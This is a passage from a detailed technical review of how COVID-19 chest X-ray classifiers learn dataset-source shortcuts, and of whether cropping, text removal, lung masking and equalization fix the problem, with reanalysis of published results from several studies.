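Ben Ahmed and colleagues did not train the same models on uncropped images, so their results show that cropping was not enough to make the models work elsewhere, but not how much it helped. Without cropping, the external AUC of 0.63 might have been lower or the same. The researchers also acknowledged that they had too few sources, and too little information about how the owners had processed the files, to say exactly what caused the gap. They had no X-rays of the same patient from two sources, which would have helped to separate the effects.

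*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* compares cropped images with uncropped ones. Cropping to a box around the lungs lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1.3%, and isolating the lungs lowered it by about 2%. Such a small loss could mean that the corner text had hardly mattered, or that the network had switched to other cues. The researchers then trained on images with the lungs removed, and accuracy barely changed. In some cases it was higher than with the lungs isolated. The network can clearly use cues outside the lungs, and the corner text is probably not the only one.

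### Studies that removed only the text

The cleanest experiment would delete the text from a COVID-19 collection, change nothing else, and test whether a classifier could still identify each image's source. No published study appears to have done this. Many developers removed text alongside other steps, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the text. *COVID-19 Detection Using Deep Learning Algorithm on Chest X-ray Images* combined text removal with histogram equalization and extra training images made by flipping and shifting the originals. *Deep learning-based analysis of COVID-19 X-ray images* combined it with two kinds of contrast enhancement and a noise filter.

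Some studies removed only the text, but for other purposes. *Enhancing Deep Learning Based Classifiers with Inpainting Anatomical Side Markers (L/R Markers)* (2022) describes a system that finds the L and R markers on chest X-rays and fills in only those regions, to improve disease classifiers on images from several hospitals. Dack and Dai used black patches in their source-identification tests, though on general chest X-ray collections.

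*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares et al., 2025) compared models trained on three sets of images: the originals, copies with the text inpainted, and copies with black boxes over the text. The models classified views as front-to-back or back-to-front, which lettering such as "portable" can give away. The model trained on the originals did significantly worse when the text was removed from the test images, while the models trained without text performed well. The text-removal tool cleared all the text from 88.5% of the images, and another 8.9% had none to begin with.

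This is good evidence that a model will use text when it is available and other features when it isn't. A model that predicts the view of an X-ray can use the position of the shoulders or the size of the heart, which are legitimate clues. But a model trained to detect COVID-19 on a confounded dataset can just as easily use another sign of the image's source.

A patch over the text can also become a shortcut, as *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* explains for knee X-rays. Right and left markers sit on opposite sides of the image, so the position of a black rectangle over the marker still reveals which knee is shown. The researchers cropped the markers out instead.

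Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, took a different approach and let a network decide what to erase. They placed a "lens" in front of the classifier and trained the two against each other. The classifier tries to predict the diagnosis, and the lens tries to make it fail by changing a small part of the image. For each pixel, the lens produces a replacement value R and a weight A between 0 and 1, and the new pixel is:

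I′ = A × R + (1 − A) × I

where I is the original value. If A is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and if A is 1 the lens replaces it completely. Training penalizes the lens once the average of A over the image passes a set limit, which was 0.25% for the X-rays. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 125 pixels, or a square of 11 by 11. The lens can afford to erase a letter but not a lung.

The method worked well on artificial shortcuts confined to one spot. When the researchers marked small photographs with a dot whose colour revealed the answer, accuracy on clean test images fell from 75.1% to 28.5%. The lens brought it back to 70.5%. The method was much less effective against a text watermark spread across the whole image. The watermark reduced accuracy on a two-class task from 78.9% to 52.4%, close to guessing, and the lens raised it only to 61.0%.

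On COVID-QU-Ex, a collection of healthy, COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays, the classifier without the lens focused on the corners, mostly where there was text. With the lens, the markers disappeared and the heat maps shifted towards more relevant areas, including the lungs. Müller and colleagues had no shortcut-free X-rays to test on, so the heat maps are their only evidence that the classifier improved. Differences in sharpness, noise and compression affect the whole image, and they left shortcuts of that kind to future work.

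## Could a classifier still name the source after the lungs were isolated?

Yes, a classifier could still name the source, though less reliably than before. Lung masking removes far more of the image than cutting off the lettering does. Teixeira and colleagues tested source identification before and after masking and cropping their images, and Trivedi and colleagues tested it before and after masking combined with histogram equalization. The scores fell in both experiments but stayed above chance. It is harder to say how much of the remaining performance came from a true source signal, because source and disease coincide in most of these data.

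### Three sources, with and without masks

Teixeira and colleagues gathered 2,678 X-rays from eight public sources. For the source test, they labeled each image as Cohen's collection, RSNA, or "Other", which covered the six small sources.

| Source label | COVID-19 | Other lung opacity | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 418 | 140 | 16 | 574 |
| RSNA | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Other | 85 | 19 | 0 | 104 |

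"Lung opacity" here means pneumonia from any cause except COVID-19. The researchers trained three standard image networks, all pretrained on everyday photographs, to identify an image's source, once using full images and once using only the isolated lungs. They held back 536 images for testing. During training they randomly flipped and tilted the images and varied their brightness and contrast, which should have made small differences of that kind less useful as clues.

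These are the F1 scores on the test images:

| Network | Cohen, full | Cohen, masked | RSNA, full | RSNA, masked | Other, full | Other, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Teixeira and colleagues summarize this as a fall in the best average from 0.93 before masking to 0.78 after. That average covers only Cohen and RSNA. They left out "Other" because it mixes six sources, which is reasonable, since the networks had only 61 training images for it. With all three labels included, though, the average for VGG16 falls from 0.83 to 0.52.

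The researchers were most worried about RSNA, which supplied nearly all their negatives and still had an F1 score of 0.91 after masking. RSNA accounts for 386 of the 536 test images, so a program that labeled every image "RSNA" would score 0.84 for that label. Masking removed about half of the networks' advantage over that baseline. But the same program would score 0 for Cohen and average only 0.42 over the two labels, so the masked networks were clearly not just guessing the largest class.

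Part of the fall could be due to the cropping rather than the masking, because cropping reduced differences in zoom and position.

### Could the same patient appear on both sides?

If a patient has several X-rays, a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. A network could then match the patient's anatomy, much of which is still visible after masking, and predict the source of the training X-ray.

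For their diagnostic models, Teixeira and colleagues kept all of a patient's images in the same set, and they warned that simple random splitting could leak information. For the source test, they describe only a "random holdout" split. It was a different split, with 536 test images instead of 519, and the description doesn't rule out the same patient appearing in both the training and test sets. If images were assigned individually, a patient with two X-rays would have had a 32% chance of having one in each set, since a fifth of the images went into the test set.

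Patient overlap between the training and test sets is most likely in Cohen's collection. When Trivedi and colleagues kept only each patient's first image, they had 289 COVID-19 images from that collection, while Teixeira's group used 418. The two groups may have downloaded different versions, but repeat X-rays probably explain some of the gap. An overlap would have raised the Cohen scores both with and without masks, so it is a poor explanation for the fall, but it could account for part of the 0.65 that remained.

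### What happened to the diagnosis

Teixeira and colleagues also trained the three networks to sort the images by diagnosis. The F1 scores were:

| Network | COVID-19, full | COVID-19, masked | Lung opacity, full | Lung opacity, masked | Normal, full | Normal, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
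| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

After masking, the best score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83, while the best score for lung opacity fell from 0.91 to 0.89 and the best for normal lungs stayed at 0.92. The researchers had expected masking to help. They suspect that the networks had been using the words "AP Portable", which appear on bedside images of very ill patients. That would fit the pattern, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the networks lost a shortcut or useful medical detail.

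The size of the drop also depends on the network. VGG16 lost 0.11, while InceptionV3 lost only 0.03. The overall difference between full and masked images had a p-value of 0.019 and a Bayes factor of 2.1. That Bayes factor is weak evidence, since it means the scores were only about twice as probable if masking made a difference as if it made none. The source test had a Bayes factor of 4.6, which is stronger evidence but still not overwhelming.

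Dhont and colleagues found that masking did not change the performance of four networks trained on COVIDx, and concluded that the bias came from overall differences in contrast or noise. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues started with isolated lungs and gradually uncovered the rest of the image. With COVID-19 images from Cohen and healthy controls from CheXpert, a Stanford archive, the extra background did not raise accuracy, so the lungs already contained whatever the network needed.

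### Where the networks looked

Teixeira and colleagues used Grad-CAM and LIME to see which parts of the images mattered. LIME hides different patches of an image and records how the prediction changes. They ran both methods on every test image and merged the results into one map per network and diagnosis. This is better than the usual practice of showing a few examples, which may have been picked because they looked good.

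With full images, the maps often highlighted the upper corners, where the lettering usually is. For lung opacity and normal chests, the VGG16 and InceptionV3 maps highlighted almost none of the lung area. With masked images, the highlighted areas moved into the lungs, and the outline of the lungs was visible in every map. Only VGG16 on lung opacity also gave a lot of weight to regions outside the lungs.

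The change shows that the networks had stopped using the corners, but the corners were now black and contained little they could use. The maps also can't rule out a source signal within the lungs.

### Training on one COVID-19 source and testing on others

Teixeira and colleagues then tried a harder diagnostic test, using only masked images and keeping each COVID-19 source out of either the training or the test data. They split the data into two parts, one with all 418 of Cohen's COVID-19 images and the other with the 85 from ActualMed and Figure 1. They trained on one part and tested on the other, then swapped them. InceptionV3 reached an average F1 score of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.9.

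The test can't support the researchers' conclusion that their model was identifying COVID-19 and not the database, because each half also contained 1,000 negative images from RSNA. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and say that the test is not entirely free of bias. A program that called every RSNA image negative and everything else COVID-19 would score an F1 of 0.84 on the half with Cohen's images and 0.90 on the other half, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.99. None of the three networks reached those F1 scores.

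The networks may still have learned some real signs of COVID-19. Cohen's half included 156 negatives from Cohen's own collection, so a network that treated every non-RSNA image as COVID-19 would have got those wrong in training. But a model could score highly here without using any signs of disease, as long as it could recognise RSNA images. The source test suggests that a model could still recognise them fairly well after masking.

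### A simpler classifier, and features nobody had retrained

Trivedi and colleagues asked a slightly different question: do networks that were never trained to identify sources produce the necessary information anyway?

They passed each X-ray through an existing network and recorded the list of numbers, or features, that it produced just before its final decision. The network stayed frozen, meaning that its settings did not change. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the source from the features. For each source k, the regression computes a weighted sum of the features z and turns the sums into probabilities:

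s_k = w_k · z + b_k

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_5))

The classifier learns only the weights w_k and the constant b_k, so it can only use differences that the features already make easy to find. A good score therefore indicates that such differences exist between the sources. A poor score would be less informative, since a more flexible classifier might still identify the source.

The researchers extracted features with three networks. The first was a DenseNet121 trained on pre-pandemic chest X-rays, the second was another DenseNet121 trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the third was COVID-Net, trained on COVIDx itself. As a crude comparison, they also used each image's histogram, which contains no information about where anything is.

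The results below are for the five collections in COVIDx, averaged over five rounds of tenfold cross-validation. In each round, each tenth of the data served once as the test set. "Processed" means masked and equalized.

| Features | AUC, original | AUC, processed | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
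| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| COVID-Net | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

For the three networks, the AUC fell from 0.89–0.95 to 0.71–0.84. The AUC for the histogram fell almost to chance, as one would hope after equalization. The network features stayed well above chance, so they must have captured something beyond the overall distribution of grey levels. The ImageNet features worked best before and after processing, even though that network had never been trained on X-rays.

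The researchers kept one image per patient in COVIDx, so this test largely avoids the other study's overlap problem. But they tested masking and equalization only together, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Why the accuracy looks so much worse than the AUC

The balanced accuracies after processing were more encouraging. The three networks' features gave only 0.26 to 0.35, compared with 0.20 for blind guessing among five sources. Those figures alone might suggest that preprocessing had nearly worked.

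To get a good AUC, the classifier only has to give a source a higher probability on images from that source than on other images. Accuracy counts how often the classifier makes the correct source the most probable of the five. In COVIDx that is very difficult for the small sources, because 14,863 of the 15,312 images come from RSNA.

Figure 1 supplied 35 images and RSNA supplied 14,863, so before looking at an image, the odds that it came from Figure 1 rather than RSNA are 35 to 14,863. If a Figure 1 image has features that are 100 times as likely in Figure 1 as in RSNA, the odds rise to 3,500 to 14,863, a probability of about 19% if only those two sources are considered. The classifier wrongly predicts RSNA, and would predict Figure 1 only if the features were more than about 425 times as likely there. But 19% is far above the usual probability for Figure 1, about 0.2%, so the image still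 ranks near the top when images are sorted by that probability, which raises the AUC.

The AUC is a better guide than the accuracy to how much source signal was left. Trivedi and colleagues say that neither score is sensitive to class imbalance, which is true of the averaging because it gives every source the same weight. But a logistic regression trained on unbalanced data is strongly biased toward predicting RSNA unless the imbalance is corrected, and they describe no correction. The low accuracies mostly show that the signal was seldom strong enough to overcome odds of several hundred to one in favor of RSNA.

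A diagnostic model doesn't have to overcome them in the same way, because even a small shift in its COVID-19 score from a weak source signal will improve its ranking of the images.

### Was the classifier detecting disease instead?

Because source and disease coincide, a classifier in either experiment could have identified the source partly by detecting the disease. If so, its score after masking would be encouraging.

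Suppose a program detected COVID-19 perfectly but had no other information, and labeled every COVID-19 image "Cohen" and the rest "RSNA". Based on the counts from Teixeira and colleagues, its F1 scores over the whole collection would be 0.78 for Cohen and 0.96 for RSNA, an average of 0.87. The real networks averaged 0.91 to 0.93 on full images, so they must have been using something besides the presence of COVID-19. On masked images, their averages no longer exceeded 0.87.

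On masked images, VGG16 had an F1 score of 0.83 for COVID-19. If the imaginary program had the same error rate, with equal precision and recall and its mistakes spread evenly across the sources, it would score about 0.66 for Cohen and 0.92 for RSNA. VGG16 scored 0.65 and 0.91, so disease detection alone could account for all of the source score that remained after masking.

That doesn't mean it did, because the 0.83 may itself have come partly from recognising the source, which would make the argument circular. The two tasks are so nearly the same in this collection that neither score shows what the other measures. Teixeira and colleagues also say that the two effects are hard to isolate with these data.

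Trivedi and colleagues avoided this problem in their second test, which used only COVID-19 images. They replaced RSNA with the Chinese collection from their external test, keeping the number of sources at five.

| Features | AUC, original | AUC, processed | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
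| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| COVID-Net | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

After masking and equalization, the network features still gave AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91, retaining more than four-fifths of their advantage over chance. The accuracies are also higher than in the first test. This fits the explanation above, because the largest source now has 80% of the images instead of 97%.

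This is the best answer to the objection, but the Chinese collection supplied 1,690 of the 2,111 images, so every other source is compared mainly with that one. A classifier that could separate the Chinese images from the rest, but could not tell the four COVIDx collections apart, would reach an average AUC of about 0.94 and a balanced accuracy of 0.40. After processing, only the two DenseNets had a balanced accuracy above 0.40, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.10, so there is little evidence that the four COVIDx collections could still be told apart.

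Disease severity might also help separate the Chinese images from the others, but it would have to differ very consistently between the two groups to put images in the right order about nine times out of ten. Repeat X-rays of the same patients are another possible explanation, since the researchers mention keeping one image per patient only for COVIDx.

The test cannot compare RSNA, the source that matters most for the COVIDx shortcut, with any other source. The only COVIDx images that would allow such a comparison within one diagnosis are of other pneumonia, with 28 from Cohen and 6,012 from RSNA.

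Prajapati, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets*, compared RSNA with another collection while holding the diagnosis fixed, but they equalized the images without masking them. They took 200 X-rays of healthy chests from each of RSNA and CheXpert, and reduced the pixels of each image to two numbers with a method that keeps similar images close together. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart, and repeated the test with pneumonia patients. Chance was 0.50 in both tests.

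| RSNA against CheXpert | No processing | Histogram equalization | CLAHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 0.925 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Disease cannot explain the 0.90 score among healthy people, so the RSNA images did carry a source signal. Ordinary equalization removed much of what this classifier could use, and CLAHE removed less. But the test sets had only 40 images. A score of 0.65 is 26 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The method also reduced each image to two numbers, so the lower scores may reflect its limits more than the content of the images. It still separated other pairs well after equalization, including healthy RSNA and healthy Shenzhen images with 97.5% accuracy, although Prajapati and colleagues note that the Shenzhen set includes children.

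A network trained end to end can do far better than a two-number summary. After Dack and Dai masked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them, a ResNet-50 still identified the source with 98.96% accuracy.

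## Did preprocessed models work on X-rays from new hospitals?

Diagnostic models trained on preprocessed images performed much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Lung masking seems to have helped a little, and some of the drop in performance probably had causes other than shortcuts.

### Borrowed negatives in Turin

Tartaglione and colleagues proposed histogram equalization followed by lung masking to remove bias from combined datasets. They also had X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital, which most groups lacked in early 2020. In the second half of March, a radiology unit in Turin X-rayed patients who had a fever or respiratory symptoms and were due a swab test. The collection contains 447 images from 386 patients, with 297 images from people who tested positive and 150 from people who tested negative.

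The researchers had few negative images, so in one experiment they added 102 from the Guangzhou children's collection to 207 positive and 105 negative images from Turin. They equalized and masked all of the images, then used them to train a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network that they had first trained to recognise pneumonia in the Guangzhou children.

| Test images | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
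|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin and Guangzhou | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Turin only | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Both tests used the same 90 positive images from Turin and differed only in their negatives. Recall therefore could not change, so the useful comparison is specificity, the share of uninfected patients' images that a model correctly labels negative. The network labeled 11 of Turin's own 45 negatives correctly and the other 34 as COVID-19.

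The mixed test should have exposed this too. The researchers describe it as having 90 negatives, half of them from Turin. With 34 of the Turin images wrong, specificity could not have exceeded 0.62. The published scores would fit exactly if the test had 669 negatives, 45 from Turin and 624 from Guangzhou. In that case, the network got only 3 of the Guangzhou images wrong, and there were so many of them that the Turin failures barely lowered the overall specificity.

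Two-thirds of the Turin training images were positive, and none of the Guangzhou ones were. A model that could recognise the collection but not the disease would do best by calling every Turin image positive, which is close to what this network did. It may have recognised the Guangzhou children by the size or shape of their lungs, even after masking. But age can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers took negatives from RSNA, whose patients are mostly adults, specificity was 0.95 on the mixed test and 0.31 in Turin.

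These networks had already trained on images from Turin, so an unfamiliar machine or a different population can't explain their balanced accuracy of 0.56 there. A ResNet-18 trained on the Turin images alone also had a balanced accuracy of 0.56, with an AUC of 0.67. Adding images from elsewhere therefore made the network no better at telling infected Turin patients from uninfected ones, but it did make the network label more Turin images positive and gave it a misleadingly high internal score.

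Tartaglione and colleagues also examined the network's features with t-SNE, a method that plots each image as a dot and tries to keep images with similar features close together. The Turin and Guangzhou images formed separate clusters, whether or not the Turin patients had COVID-19. The researchers also plotted the Turin images with the RSNA images, which, like the Guangzhou images, were all negative. No clear clusters appeared. A network that had learned the signs of COVID-19 should have separated the RSNA images from those of infected Turin patients, so this network probably hadn't separated the Turin and Guangzhou images by disease.

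t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the gaps between groups, so the plot would be weak evidence on its own. The predictions agree with it, though. On a test set that combined Turin and RSNA negatives, the network's specificity was again only 0.24.

### The claim that preprocessing helped

These results show that equalization and masking were not enough. Tartaglione and colleagues also claimed that results on other datasets were even worse without them, and gave one example. The network trained on Turin and Guangzhou images had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on the Turin collection without preprocessing, compared with 0.91 with it.

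But the 0.91 is the score on the mixed test. On the Turin images, the paper's table gives 0.56 with preprocessing. Taken literally, the figures mean preprocessing made the result worse.

The diagnostic odds ratio was also lower with preprocessing. This ratio divides the odds that a model flags an infected patient by the odds that it flags an uninfected one, so a value of 1 means the model cannot tell them apart. The researchers report 8.31 without preprocessing and, in their table, 2.32 in Turin with it.

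The appendix does not settle the matter because it has no results without preprocessing. It covers seven networks trained on the Turin and Guangzhou images, with balanced accuracies between 0.53 and 0.61 in Turin. The 0.73 is also odd, because no combination of right and wrong answers on 90 positive and 45 negative images gives both a balanced accuracy of 0.73 and an odds ratio of 8.31. Either the researchers used different test images for that run or one of the figures is wrong. Tartaglione and colleagues had reported the same two numbers in their April preprint, also without a supporting table.

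As reported, the comparison changes both the preprocessing and the test images, so it cannot support the claim. If the researchers meant to write that the 0.73 came from the mixed test, preprocessing raised the internal score, but that score doesn't measure performance at other hospitals. If the 0.73 really came from Turin, preprocessing removed something useful, which could have been real signs of disease or the tubes and bedside lettering that marked the sickest patients.

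### From Cohen's collection to Turin

The same researchers did run a proper test on a new hospital. They took networks trained on Cohen's collection and tested them on the Turin images:

| Network | Cohen recall | Cohen specificity | Turin recall | Turin specificity | Turin balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
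| COVID-Net | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The internal test had only ten positive and five negative images, so even a perfect score means very little. On the 135 images in the Turin test, all three networks performed close to chance. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 classified nearly everyone as infected, while COVID-Net classified nearly everyone as uninfected. A different cut-off could correct that imbalance but would not improve the AUC, which was only 0.61 for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found similarly poor performance on cropped images from unseen sources.

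### Five networks, with and without masking

Dhont and colleagues ran a larger experiment on two collections and reported results with and without masking. One collection was a later version of COVIDx, in which all the negatives still came from RSNA. The other came from a single databank in the Valencia region of Spain, with images from 11 medical centres. For the Valencia set, they kept only X-rays taken on the same day as a viral test, and the negatives included patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Each test set had 300 positives and 300 negatives.

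They equalized every image, trained four standard networks on each collection, and tested COVID-Net exactly as its makers had released it. Then they repeated the work for the four standard networks with every pixel outside the lungs set to zero. These are the precision and recall of the networks trained on COVIDx:

| Network | COVIDx | Valencia | COVIDx, masked | Valencia, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
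| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| COVID-Net | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.41 | – | – |

Half the test images were positive, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.50. These networks' precision on the Valencia patients was only slightly higher.

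The networks trained in Valencia had unimpressive scores, but those scores changed less on COVIDx. Without masking, precision was 0.65 to 0.76 on other Valencia images and 0.58 to 0.82 on COVIDx, while recall was 0.59 to 0.71 on Valencia images and 0.57 to 0.72 on COVIDx. With masking, precision was 0.65 to 0.69 on Valencia images and 0.66 to 0.82 on COVIDx, while recall was 0.56 to 0.71 on Valencia images and 0.57 to 0.69 on COVIDx.

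The researchers concluded that masking made no difference to the networks trained on COVIDx, which is roughly true of the internal scores. On the Valencia images, though, recall rose with masking by 0.16 for both ResNet50 and DenseNet201, and their precision improved slightly. Recall fell by 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.04 for InceptionV3.

Balanced accuracy makes the overall effect easier to see, and it follows from the published figures. Without masking, ResNet50 found 48% of the 300 infected Valencia patients, or 144. A precision of 0.61 means that it also raised about 92 false alarms, so it cleared 69% of the uninfected. The balanced accuracy is the average of 48% and 69%, about 0.59. The same calculation, averaged over the four standard networks, gives:

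| Trained on | Tested on | Equalized | Equalized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| COVIDx | Valencia | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Valencia | Valencia | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Valencia | COVIDx | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Masking improved the cross-dataset scores slightly, by about 0.04 in both directions, but the researchers do not report how much the scores vary from one training run to the next. The gap between the internal and external scores of the COVIDx networks remained very large.

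### Swapping the sources

Dhont and colleagues also built two training sets, each combining the positives from one collection with the negatives from the other. They tested each network on the opposite combination, so the collection that supplied the positives in training supplied the negatives in testing.

Networks trained on Valencia positives and COVIDx negatives had recall of 0.98 to 1.00 on their internal test. When the sources of positives and negatives were swapped, their precision was only 0.30 to 0.44, which implies that they flagged about 95% or more of the uninfected Valencia patients. Networks trained on COVIDx positives and Valencia negatives found just 4% to 8% of the infected Valencia patients.

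This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance, because the networks flagged uninfected people more often than infected ones. As with the AUC of 0.38 that Ben Ahmed and colleagues reported, the most likely explanation is that the networks were sorting the images mainly by source, despite equalization. The researchers did not publish the swap test with masked images, which would have checked more directly whether masking weakened the shortcut.

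### What a failed test can prove

A model's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had also supplied the training images, and 0.67 on the second. Both sets began in early 2020, but the first ended in February 2021 and the second in January 2022.

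The Valencia images were probably also harder to classify than the COVIDx images, since Dhont and colleagues chose the positives by viral test and some may have shown no signs of disease. Viral tests also miss some infections, so a few of the "uninfected" patients may have had COVID-19. No model could classify all of these cases correctly from the X-ray alone.

The networks trained in Valencia are therefore a fairer benchmark than the internal score on COVIDx. Without masking, they averaged 0.70 on the Valencia patients, compared with 0.58 for the COVIDx networks. With masking, the scores were 0.66 and 0.61. The gap shrank from 0.12 to 0.05, partly because the COVIDx networks improved and partly because the Valencia networks got worse. Even this benchmark may be too high, since the Valencia networks could have learned shortcuts that work only in Valencia.

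The preprocessed models were still too inaccurate for screening. When Dhont and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 90% of infected patients, precision in the cross-dataset tests was between 0.51 and 0.58. At that cut-off, the networks would also have had to flag roughly 65% to 86% of uninfected patients.

### What a passed test can hide

A model may score well on external data without relying on signs of the disease. Dhont and colleagues made heat maps for the networks trained on unmasked Valencia images, whose scores had held up fairly well, and found that the most influential areas were often outside the lungs. They agreed with DeGrave and colleagues that external testing alone may not be enough.

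External images can also have the same flaw as the training images. COVIDx is an awkward external test for the Valencia networks because any feature that separates RSNA from the other sources can raise or lower their scores. Such a feature may explain why DenseNet201's precision rose from 0.76 in Valencia to 0.82 on COVIDx. In the cross-source test by Teixeira and colleagues, RSNA supplied negatives to both halves, so the old shortcut still worked.

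The most favourable external result for masking should be read with the same caution. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* compares two DenseNet201 networks that classified equalized images as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. On 150 external images, the network with masking classified 78.7% correctly and the one without it 74.0%, a difference of seven images. The estimated 95% ranges for their accuracy, 69.5% to 82.6% and 64.6% to 78.6%, overlap heavily. The masked network also had an extra normalization step, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

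All 50 external COVID-19 images came from a hospital in Hannover, and the other 100 external images came from CheXpert in California. The researchers got the Hannover images through Cohen's collection, which also supplied every COVID-19 image in the training set. If that collection had left a trace in its files, such as a compression pattern, a network could have used it in both training and testing. The researchers also used another 87 images from Hannover and CheXpert to choose which version of each network to keep, so neither source was entirely new at test time.

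## What in the preprocessed image still gives the source away?

A masked and equalized X-ray still shows the outline of the lungs, the texture of the tissue inside, and traces of the machine and software that produced the picture, all of which can differ between sources. Most of the studies that tested such cues separately used whole images or skipped equalization. They show which cues exist and how easily a network learns them, but give only indirect evidence about which ones survive preprocessing.

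### Outlines and anatomy

Dack and Dai, whose ResNet-50 could identify an image's collection almost perfectly from the heart and lungs, also tried images with none of the original X-ray left in them. They sampled 100,000 frontal images each from NIH, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital. They gave all the images the same compression and dimensions, and put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. They then used a segmentation network to map 14 structures in every chest, including the lungs, heart and aorta.

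From these maps they made simplified pictures and trained three networks to name the collection. An "organ map" is a set of flat shapes showing where each structure lies, and an "outline" picture has only white lines, one pixel thick, on black. These are the average F1 scores, where guessing would give about 0.25:

| Picture | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung crop, top corners blacked out | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
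| Heart and lungs only | 0.955 | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Organ map | 0.855 | 0.866 | 0.684 |
| Outlines | 0.863 | 0.886 | 0.613 |

The outlines contain no grey levels, noise or lettering, yet the ResNet-50 still scored 0.886.

Part of the explanation is that organs fill different shares of the frame. The left lung takes up 16.8% of the average PadChest image and 12.2% of the average CheXpert image. Individual images vary a lot, but if the areas follow a bell curve, the left lung would fill more of a random PadChest image than of a random CheXpert image about 79% of the time. However, NIH and MIMIC-CXR differ by only about one percentage point in each of the four areas that Dack and Dai tabulate, and the ResNet-50 still scored 0.87 and 0.85 on their outlines, so it must have used the position or shape of the organs as well.

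Differences between patients probably account for some of this. Age, sex, build and illness all affect the shape of a chest, and Dack and Dai suggest that the networks may have picked up hidden demographic differences. MIMIC-CXR has an unusually high share of intensive-care patients, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. Positioning matters too, because in a front-to-back image the heart is further from the detector and looks larger, and a patient lying in bed often can't take a full breath. Dack and Dai included every frontal view, so a collection with more bedside images would have different outlines.

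The segmentation network could also have created some of the differences in lung shape from differences in image quality. It draws the outlines from the X-ray's pixels, so it may draw smaller or smoother lungs when a collection's images are blurrier or paler. Hand-drawn outlines would have helped to separate these explanations, but drawing them for 400,000 images was impractical.

None of these collections contains COVID-19 images, and their diagnoses overlap, so a network could not identify a collection by a single disease. The network was also trained on tens of thousands of images per collection, while COVID-19 developers often had a few hundred positives. An organ map shows the whole chest, including how the radiographer framed it, which is more than a lung mask shows, especially after cropping and resizing. The results are still relevant to COVID-19 models because developers took many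 of their negatives from these collections.

### Errors in the masks

Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues were also concerned that masking could add a clue to the diagnosis through the shape of the mask. Pneumonia can make the lungs harder to segment, so a ragged or undersized mask could suggest the disease.

They were worried about this because of an experiment in which they trained networks to separate pneumonia patients from controls within one collection at a time, while blacking out more and more of the lung area. With the lungs completely hidden, the AUC was still almost 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on RSNA and about 0.74 on CheXpert. Some of that performance may have come from legitimate clues, since the heart and chest wall also change with age and illness. But the black area had the shape of the lungs, so its outline could have helped the networks identify the pneumonia patients.

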